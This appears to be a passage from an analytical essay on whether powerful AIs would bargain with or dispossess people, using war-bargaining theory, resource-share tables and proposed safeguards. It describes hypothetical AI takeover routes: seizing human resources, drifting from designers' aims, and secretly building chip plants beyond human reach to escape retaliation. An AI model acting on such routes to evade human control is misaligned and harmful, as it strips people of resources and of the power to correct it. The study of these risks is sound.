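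War also destroys resources. In Salib and Goldstein's example, it destroys 20 percent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. We can extend the example to stronger AIs. An AI with a chance p of winning a war that destroys a share d of all resources can expect p(1 − d) from fighting, so it would leave people at most 1 − p(1 − d).

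| AI's chance of winning | Share destroyed | Most that people could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 20 percent | 60 percent |
| 99 percent | 20 percent | 21 percent |
| 99 percent | 1 percent | 2 percent |
| 99.99 percent | 0.01 percent | 0.02 percent |

(This paragraph's calculations were made for this reference.) If the AI had the whole solar system, 0.02 percent of it would be more than enough for people. That share isn't enough while the AI's industry is still on Earth. At the density of Bangladesh, about 1,300 people per square kilometer, eight billion people would fill 4 percent of the world's land, and people now farm far more than that. So people need a large share early on, and they may have lost the power to demand a share by the time a tiny one would be enough.

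The two sides also have to agree on the odds. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of the resources, the AI puts its chance of winning at 99 percent, and people put theirs at 50. The AI then wants at least 79 percent and people want at least 40, so no division satisfies both. The AI could explain how it would win, but then people could try to prevent it. Fearon describes a similar problem before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain of winning, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan couldn't show them how strong it was without revealing its plans.

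Like the taxes and purchases in Thompson's model, these trades protect people only until machines can do their work. *AGI and War* observes that most of the value of production currently goes to people, so for now destroying them would destroy most of what there is to win. Repeated interaction doesn't always prevent conflict either. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate next time, however long they expect to be neighbors, because the victim will be dead.

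Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives would stop working for a very powerful AI. If it could win a war while losing almost nothing, or could do everything it wanted at once, it would do best to take people's resources, and granting it rights would make no difference: "We are dead either way." For weaker AIs, they argue that rights would at worst delay a conflict that would otherwise come immediately. That may be a good reason to adopt their proposal now, but it does little for people once they can no longer intervene.

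### When the delay would have no end

Four things could still make the delay permanent. People would need to know when one had failed, preferably while another was still protecting them.

The AI might have goals that it can fully satisfy before its industry harms anyone, in which case its power use would level off. If power use is still doubling when waste heat has warmed the Earth by 1 degree, only 2.6 more doublings would bring the warming to 6 degrees. People should then assume that the AI's power use will level off too late to prevent harm, or never.

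The AI might also care about people and keep caring. Kindness that requires no sacrifice from the AI is weak evidence of this. A better test comes when industry on Earth's surface begins to overheat the planet, because an AI that cared enough about people would then slow down or move its factories.

One good result wouldn't show that the conflict can be put off indefinitely, because the AI will change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI that shares its designers' aims may not keep them, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned systems. Developers could try to train the AI to show restraint. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses a similar measure for countries, which could write respect for each other's sovereignty into the specifications their AIs learn to follow. It adds that current training methods sometimes fail to produce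 the intended behavior. A clear sign of failure would be a new version of the AI that shrank the territory its predecessor had left to people.

Several AIs of similar strength might enforce rules on one another that also protected human property. Each would have a selfish reason to enforce them if it feared that an AI that robbed people would rob other AIs next. This protection fails if the AIs adopt one set of rules for themselves and another for people, so the first unpunished seizure from people is a bad sign. It also fails if one AI outgrows the rest. If an AI starts with a tenth of all industry and doubles its holdings every 10 months, while the others double theirs every 12, it has half of all industry after 16 years (calculated for this reference).

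Finally, people might keep the power to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that people could trigger in an emergency to cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips. Triggering it might do people only modest harm, because most ordinary computing runs on simpler hardware. They also suggest that people keep adding to such powers as AIs get stronger. The threat doesn't have to grow, as long as the damage people could do stays larger than what the AI would gain by taking what they have. But the AI has a strong reason to build chip plants where people can't reach them, and to keep them secret. The threat would no longer deter the AI once those plants could supply everything needed to build more plants.
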